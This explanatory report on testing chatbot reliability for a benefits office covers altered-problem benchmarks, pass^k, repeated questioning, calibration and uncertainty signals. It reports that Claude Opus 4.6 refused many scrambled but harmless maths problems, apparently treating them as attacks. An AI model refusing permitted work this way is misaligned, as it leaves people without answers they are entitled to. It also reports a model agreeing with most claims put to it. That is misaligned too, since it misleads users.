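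*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 retest of those remarks and argues that many of them are ambiguous. If a question mentions that some items were on sale last month, a reader may reasonably wonder which price to use. Since the original questions with remarks were not public, the retest used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, GPT-4o's score fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the remarks were truly irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by no more than two points, which could have been chance.

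This is good evidence that ambiguity explains much of the drop, because GPT-4o appeared in both studies, but it is weaker evidence that the problem is gone. With 117 questions, the study could easily miss a drop of a few points. A language model also chose which questions to keep, and it may have removed remarks that mislead language models but would confuse few people, like the one in the kiwi question.

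For the office, an answer is wrong whether the model misunderstood a remark or reasoned badly. Claimants often include irrelevant details, such as a loan they repaid years ago. The office should put such details in its test questions and have staff record whether the model ignores them, uses them correctly or asks what the claimant meant.

### How newer models handle altered problems

Newer models are much less affected by this kind of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 school problems in seven ways, at increasing strength. Rewording and reformatting did little harm to the stronger models' accuracy, and only the older GPT-4o-mini became far less accurate when the researchers added distracting material. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly finished solutions that contained errors. The accuracy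 of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most one percentage point. Gemini pointed out the error and corrected it.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered them in stranger ways. They reversed the words, mixed two problems together or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the model how to recover the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two models with publicly available weights.

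Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. It may have refused because its safety training had taught it to treat scrambled text as an attack. On the office's scale, a refusal does much less damage than a mistake. A test that reports only the percentage of correct answers doesn't distinguish between the two.

A strong model can handle one alteration well and do much worse on a very similar one. Gemini got 99% of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The researchers also asked models to solve several ordinary problems in one message, and every open model they tested became less accurate on the last problem. A claimant who asks four questions at once may also get a worse answer to the fourth, so the office should test long messages as well as single questions.

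None of these models is still its developer's newest. The tests show that models have quickly become better at solving altered problems, but not whether a model got better at reasoning in general or was just trained on more varied problems. Researchers would need to know exactly what the training data contained to tell which happened.

### A model with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task. In each problem, the model gets a short string of letters and has to apply two operations in turn. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the intermediate result as well as the answer, which imitates step-by-step reasoning, or chain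 of thought.

The models were right every time on combinations from their training data. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter twice. Although the training included each operation, these models got the whole solution right only 0.01% of the time. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

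The written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On the missing pair, the steps were correct but the answers were nearly always wrong. In another test, the researchers trained a model to shift the alphabet first and move a letter second, then tested it with the order reversed. The order doesn't affect the result, so the answers were all correct, but the steps were all wrong. Office staff should therefore not accept an answer just because the explanation looks sound.

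Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning works on problems close to the training data and becomes fragile even under moderate shifts. They also prove a bound. If errors are scored from 0 to 1, then with probability 1 − δ,

error on new problems ≤ error on training problems + 2Δ + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and Δ, the total variation distance, measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. Like other bounds of this kind, it allows accuracy to collapse after a large shift but does not predict that it will. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least 1, which is consistent with any accuracy at all. The case for the conclusion has to come from the experiments.

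Those experiments clearly show that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a rule it can apply to new combinations. It is less clear whether this holds for large language models. The small models saw only two operations in a few combinations, so they had little reason to learn a general rule. Ordinary training data contains a huge variety of methods and examples, and the work of Ruis and colleagues on influential documents suggests that larger models do learn procedures from it. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they further trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the artificial task. But they also found that adding about 15 examples of the missing kind per 100,000 was enough for a model to learn it quickly.

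The researchers acknowledge that their task may not capture the richness of natural language. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a question is from a commercial model's secret training data. This makes the theory hard to test on such models. Whenever a model solves a new problem, a sceptic can suggest that its training data contained something similar, so the best test is a problem that nobody had solved before.

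### The new mathematics of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

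A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT must take a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI found a faster method, with a proof in Lean, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that one of its own models had found the core of such a method with no human input.

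These results settle one part of the dispute by showing that models can produce correct results that nobody had found before, and that were therefore not in their training data. The refutation is especially strong evidence, because many published papers had relied on the hypothesis, and a model that only repeated the literature would have relied on it too. One could still describe the proofs as new combinations of known techniques, which human mathematicians also produce. But if such combinations can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we learn little about a model's limits by describing its work this way.

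A proof shows that at least one attempt succeeded, which is what pass@k measures. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000. The proofs therefore do not show how often a model will be right on a particular unfamiliar task, or refute the narrower claim that accuracy tends to fall as problems become less like the training data. A model that helps to prove a famous theorem may still get some elementary questions wrong. Mathematicians can discard the failures, but a claimant gets one answer and cannot recognise a bad one.

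### What a proof checker adds

Mathematicians can discard the failures because Lean identifies them. A proof in Lean states each definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however plausible the proof looks. It rejects the proof if even one step among 17 million lines is invalid.

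Checking proofs with Lean separates the reliability of the result from the reliability of the model. Suppose a model writes a valid proof once in 100 attempts. Lean accepts that one and rejects the other 99, so every accepted proof is correct even though the model is usually wrong. With so few valid attempts, a second language model that wrongly accepted 5% of invalid proofs would be of little use as the checker, because it would accept about five invalid proofs for every valid one.

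Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended and that the proof adds no assumptions. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is far shorter than the proof and many experts can read it.

Translating the problem into code is a bigger difficulty for everyday questions. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) examines methods in which a model turns a word problem into a program, which a computer then runs to calculate the answer. If the model misunderstands the problem, the computer "executes the wrong solution with certainty". On the GSM-Symbolic questions, one such method was less robust than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, because the newer model in the study could already do the arithmetic and the program gave it no advantage.

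The benefits office could build a simple checker that compares every savings limit in an answer with the table of current limits before the answer goes out, and passes the answer to staff if a figure does not match. This would catch an answer that quoted the March limit in April, which neither a detector of unfamiliar questions nor agreement between models could do. It would miss an answer that quoted the right limit but wrongly told a claimant that a redundancy payment does not count as savings. To check that automatically, the office would need a formal version of the rule and a reliable way to extract the facts the rule requires from the claimant's message.

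## Testing whether the model is right every time

The office can use a table of current limits to catch wrong figures, but it also needs the rest of each answer to be right for every claimant who asks. Suppose a member of staff asks the chatbot whether a redundancy payment counts as savings and gets the right answer. The next person to ask may get a different one, even with the same wording. One correct answer shows that the model can answer the question, but the office has to ask it repeatedly to learn how often the model gets it right.

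### Right once or right every time

The measures pass@k and pass^k put numbers on this difference. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right and the chance that all are right are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 66%. So if four claimants ask the same question, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer.

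Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. Suppose staff ask a question eight times and get seven right answers. Half of all the possible groups of four attempts include the wrong answer, so the estimate of pass^4 is 50%. In general, with c right answers in n attempts, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Testers then average this over all the questions. Raising the observed 7/8 to the fourth power would give 59%, a shortcut that overestimates pass^4 on average.

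Models with the same overall accuracy can have different pass^4 scores, because their errors can fall on the questions in different ways. Each model in this table answers correctly 90% of the time.

| How the errors are spread | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always right on 80% of questions, right half the time on the rest | 99% | 81% |
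| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Staff could take over the questions that the model in the last row always gets wrong, but the model in the top row could get any question wrong.

Real models tend to fall between these extremes. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a test by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. In the 2025 test, which used GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were right, and all ten answers were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, that share would have been only 11%. The errors were therefore concentrated in about a quarter of the hypotheses.

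Some of this consistency probably came from a tendency to agree. The model recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, which suggests that it usually agreed with whatever statement it received, and a model that agrees with everything is right every time about the true statements. The office should therefore include plenty of questions to which the correct answer is no, such as "My savings are below the limit, so I qualify, don't I?" from someone who fails a different condition.

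### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. Suppose the office is considering an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in steps) to gather the documents for a claim. If the task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

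If failures tend to happen together, more tasks finish without any error. At best, all 20 steps fail in the same tasks, and 98% of tasks succeed, the same rate as each step. At worst, no two failures fall in the same task, so 40% of tasks contain an error and 60% succeed. Multiplying the steps' success rates without knowing how the failures are related could therefore underestimate the share of tasks that succeed by a wide margin or overestimate it by a smaller one.

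Correcting errors can help a lot. If a check after each step fixes 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the task succeeds 92% of the time. A second check that also catches 80% would leave 4% of the original errors if it worked independently of the first, but 20% if both checks missed the same ones. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities is invalid.

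Current agents are far from dependable on long tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. Researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Some failures were systematic. Agents failed to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and running them again would seldom have corrected the mistake.

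### An exam made of easy questions

Long tasks are hard, so models might do better on short, simple ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 elementary prompts, some text-only and some with images. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

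The Google team began with widely shared social media posts about models making silly mistakes, and used these and other examples to draw up a list of 23 basic abilities. They then wrote new questions, each meant to test one ability. A question had to be easy to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge to answer, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

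The final test covers 20 of the abilities and has 136 families of four prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout. The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^4 from repeated runs of one prompt to a family of related prompts. To score well, a model must succeed consistently on both repeats and close variants of a question.

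The team tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the best model, which scored 92.4%, as GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller and faster models could be much less consistent. Among the 12 models the paper compares in detail, family pass@4 was never below 98.5%, but family pass^4 went as low as 18.6%. Nearly all the failures were therefore on tasks the model could do.

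Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason before answering helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. The office accepts only typed questions, so most of these errors would not arise there unless it began to accept photographs of letters and payslips.

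### What choosing failed questions does to the scores

The Google team kept only questions that some model had failed, so the scores don't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Suppose models always get 900 of 1,000 easy questions right and get each of the other 100 right 90% of the time. Pass^4 over the whole set is about 97%. The filter removes the 900 questions that the models always get right, and the same models' pass^4 on the rest is 66%.

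The filter also keeps some questions by chance. If five models each answer a question correctly 99% of the time, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake in 20 total attempts. The filter puts the five models used for filtering at a disadvantage against later ones, because their mistakes determined which questions were kept. A newer model may have weaknesses that the filter could not find.

The test is still fair for its purpose, which is to find weaknesses and track whether developers fix them. A test full of questions that every model always gets right could do neither. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 is also real, since both come from the same questions. But the best model's 7.6% shortfall does not show how often it would fail a claimant. To estimate that, the office needs questions that represent what claimants ask, including routine ones.

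Staff could still use families of questions by writing one question for each important rule and three variations that change a name, an amount or the order of the facts. If a chatbot applies the savings rule to Maria's £4,000 but not to Ahmed's £4,200, it has not learned the rule well enough to be used.

### Whether better agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues wanted an answer that would hold over several generations of models. They tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench). Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. From the results they calculated twelve metrics, grouped under the four parts of reliability.

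| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers calculated them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Result, types of action, order of actions, and time and cost | Similarity between repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Response to tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, ability to separate successes from failures, and a combined score | Comparison of the agent's stated confidence with its results |
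| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Judgements by a language model |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

To measure the consistency of results, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. With only five runs, chance also has some effect on this metric. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

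Reliability rose much less than accuracy, and most of its gain came on τ-bench, with hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency of results remained low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across runs, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but many still did worse on reworded instructions.

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which makes their behaviour vary. The metric may be another reason, since a weak agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. The office should therefore consider consistency together with accuracy, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

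Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency would disappear if models improved until they were always right. But they point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. The results so far from ShellBench and Google's exam, which include newer models, support their view. However, their study covers two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and its 26 customer-service tasks are too few to reliably measure small differences between models.

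The number of tasks was so low because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' predictability scores almost everywhere. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so office staff should check their own key before concluding that the chatbot is overconfident.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that if nobody can predict which tenth of its tasks an agent will fail, people may still find it helpful as an assistant but should not let it work alone. If the office's model drafted replies for staff to check, variation in its answers would take up some of their time. When the model replies directly to claimants, no one checks for mistakes before the claimants rely on its answers.

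### The same questions for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on the kinds of questions the public asks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on matters of public debate. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report.

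Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But several chatbots gave different answers on different days. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, they sometimes correctly named the 2025 women's European Championship and sometimes gave 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

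Most of the chatbots gave correct figures for small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to and including 1 August, so its figure wrongly included that day's arrivals. The subtraction was correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake.

The most worrying example for a benefits office is that several chatbots gave an outdated weekly rate of support for asylum seekers. They quoted £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 more than a year earlier, in June 2025. Some also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole country. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened.

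A single check can easily miss such errors. If a chatbot quotes an old rate on one day in ten, and the days are independent, one check has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Checking every day for a week reduces that chance to 48%, and ten weeks of daily checks would almost certainly find it.

Asking five chatbots 22 questions a day for ten weeks yields about 7,700 answers. That is plenty for studying how answers vary over time, but the 22 questions are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often a chatbot is wrong in general. The companies may also have updated their models during the ten weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

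### Where the variation comes from

Some of it comes from the way software picks each token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance is involved:

probability of token i = exp(f_i / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

where f_i is the token's logit. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, one beginning the current savings limit and one beginning last year's, and the current one has a logit 2 higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the current limit 88% of the time, so about one claimant in eight gets the old figure. At 0.5 it picks the current limit 98% of the time, and at zero it always takes the token with the highest logit.

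A temperature of zero makes answers more uniform, but it doesn't give the model any new information. If last year's limit had a higher logit than this year's, every claimant would get the wrong figure. The office may also be unable to set the temperature, because many reasoning models don't let users change it. Rabanser and colleagues add that some agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

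Even at temperature zero, the same question can produce different answers because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal logits. The model then continues from a different word, and the two answers can diverge further.

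Claimants also word their questions differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, testing 13 models, the most recent from 2025, on factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model reword each question, used software to discard versions that changed the meaning, and turned off random sampling when the models answered.

Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points, but it changed results on individual questions much more. On one factual test, GPT-3.5 got 52.3% right with the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across wordings. The original and most common results differed for 16% of the questions, but gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. For 31% of the questions, some wordings produced a different result from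 others. Across all the models and tests, up to 47% of questions had conflicting results.

Some of these conflicts may come from flawed rewording. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, they agreed that both questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If 4% of rewordings are faulty and each question has five, about 18% of questions will have at least one faulty version. But Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions, so flawed rewording is unlikely to explain most of the conflicts.

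Taking the model's most common answer across different wordings of a question can recover some of the accuracy lost to rewording. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% across wordings, but its most common answer was right 93.6% of the time, close to its 94.0% on the original questions. A majority vote helps only on questions the model usually gets right. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being right, the majority of five attempts is right 99% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

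Finally, a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages each day. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them, and again afterwards. Some chatbots that had been wrong answered correctly days later, often citing the new articles, while others kept making mistakes. These changes can be improvements, and the office should want its chatbot's answers to change on the day the savings limit does. The office can avoid unwanted changes by having the chatbot search only the official rules.

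### What the office should repeat

The office needs thousands of different questions to support its strictest claim. Repeating the same questions cannot replace them, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Repetition is most useful for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm. Staff might choose 100 of these, write five versions of each and ask every version on four different days.

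That produces 2,000 answers, which would take about 167 hours to check at five minutes each. A program could do part of the checking by comparing every figure with the table of current limits and grouping answers that reach different conclusions. Staff would then read all the answers to any question with conflicting results, and a sample of the rest in case the chatbot was consistently wrong.

The chatbot would answer each question 20 times. If it gets a question wrong 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 answers will be wrong. The office can then pass that question to staff until the problem is fixed. But even if all 20 answers are right, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, or about one claimant in seven.

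## Checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy

Staff cannot read every answer before it goes out, so the office would like each answer to come with a probability that it is right. Staff could then check the doubtful ones. The probabilities are useful only if they match how often the model is right, and testing that requires a set of answers that staff have already marked as right or wrong.

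Testers sort the marked answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose the office's model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is ½ · 10 + ½ · 5 = 7.5 points.

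Many benchmarks instead report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight. In the office's example, the RMS error is √((10² + 5²)/2), or about 7.9 points. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses this measure to check models' confidence in their own mathematical proofs.

Small bins show gaps by chance. Even if a model is right exactly as often as it predicts, a bin of 20 answers at 90% confidence will be off by about five points on average. A large bin can hide errors that cancel out. For example, nine in ten answers in the 90% bin might be to simple questions and the rest to complicated ones. If the model gets 95% of the simple questions right but only 45% of the complicated ones, the bin is 90% right overall and looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model's confidence on the complicated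 questions is twice what it should be.

### Why calibration is not enough

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence, if that confidence equals its overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and reports 90% confidence every time. Its confidence scores are correct on average, but they don't help staff find the 100 wrong answers.

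Model B also gets 900 right, but it assigns 96% confidence to 900 answers, of which 864 are right, and 36% confidence to the other 100, of which 36 are right. Its calibration error is also zero. If staff take over the 100 low-confidence questions, only 36 of the model's wrong answers remain.

The AUROC measures this difference. Here it is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Model A scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and model B scores 0.80. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration, so the office needs both measures.

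The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.090 and model B 0.058. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to compare 15 models. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 82.7% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. The one person who took the test scored 0.105 despite being right only 70.5% of the time.

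A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model makes few false statements. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, a model that was always wrong and always gave 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Users who ignored the stated confidence would still be misinformed.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The way to measure a model's confidence that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities the model computes while writing. Software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, often adjusting for length because longer answers otherwise get lower scores. The result measures confidence in a particular wording, but the office needs to know how confident the model is in the meaning. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to one sentence stating the current savings limit, 35% to another sentence stating the same limit, and 25% to a sentence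 stating last year's. The most likely sentence has a probability of only 40%, although the model gives the current limit a total probability of 75%.

Some companies do not reveal these probabilities. A developer can run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty. If the open model has never seen the office's rules, it may assign a low probability to a correct answer.

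Another way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for a percentage along with its answer, which works with any model and takes almost no extra effort. The percentage is itself generated text, however, so it may not match the token probabilities. The model may only have learned that "95%" usually follows an answer. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that a model can answer only by guessing. On these, models correctly identified their answers as guesses and tended to state 25% confidence, but they were right far more often than that.

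Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model about it. In some situations, models noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly. This makes it more plausible that a model's stated confidence is based on real information, but the office would still have to check the percentages against answers marked right or wrong.

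### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model is guessing, its answers may differ from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call wrong answers of this kind confabulations. In their example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

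Their method begins by asking the question several times, usually ten, with random sampling on. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "You qualify for the supplement" and "The supplement is open to you" belong together. "You qualify for the supplement and for help with rent" goes in a separate group, because it implies the other two but they don't imply it. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of answers in group k:

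semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k)

If all ten answers give the current savings limit, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If eight give the current limit and two give last year's, it is 0.50. If the answers are split five, three and two among three different figures, it is 1.03.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. A third method, which shows the model its own answer among alternatives and measures the probability of the word "True", scored 0.698. The models were early open ones with at most 70 billion weights. The third method improved as models got larger, so it may now match semantic entropy on newer, larger models.

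The software can group answers wrongly. When some answers gave the date of a launch as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998, it treated them as conflicting. Long answers need an extra stage, in which a model splits the text into separate claims and, for each claim, writes questions it would answer. An explanation of how savings count might contain six claims, so checking it could take dozens of calls to the model.

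Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not detect errors a model makes consistently, such as those it learned from faulty training data. For example, a model that gives last year's limit all ten times it is asked has a semantic entropy of zero, even though the answer is out of date.

### Signals inside the network

If the office can run an open model on its own computers, it can also look for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from that activity without repeated sampling.

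In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search inside the models for features that responded to one group of names and not the other. One feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The same two features distinguished real from invented players, songs and cities.

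To test whether these features affected the smaller model's answers, the researchers changed the features' strength while it was answering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every question, even one about a famous player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. The features seem to work partly by controlling how much later stages of the network draw on the name, where those stages normally pick up the facts.

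The features came from the version of Gemma without post-training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works similarly, with refusal as the default. Features for "can't answer" become active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression can cause wrong answers about people whose names are familiar. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had not learned which papers he wrote.

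The office could see the same failure with any well-known benefit that has obscure rules. A model may answer because it recognises the benefit's name, even if it hasn't learned how the benefit treats savings. A signal about the whole question would be better. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small chat model that tended to be stronger before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire.

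### What post-training does to confidence

Pre-training encourages calibration of a limited kind. Suppose 70% of the relevant training texts give one savings limit and 30% give another, and the model assigns probability q to the more common figure. Its average penalty is

−0.7 · ln(q) − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The model therefore learns how often each figure occurs in its training texts. If most of those texts are out of date, it will be well calibrated about the web and badly wrong about the rules.

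Suppose the common figure has a 70% chance of being right, and post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the common figure with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model therefore learns to give the common figure every time. Its accuracy improves from 58% to 70%, but the token probability of that answer rises to nearly 100%. Repeated answers also agree, so semantic entropy falls to zero even though 30% of the answers are wrong. Real training is less extreme but pushes in the same direction, and more strongly if the reward comes from human ratings and people prefer confident answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that training on human ratings had made the model's calibration worse.

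A developer can counter this by rewarding accurate confidence as well as right answers. If the model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average Brier penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c = p. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives a penalty of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Training with this penalty rewards the model for reporting doubt while still giving its best answer.

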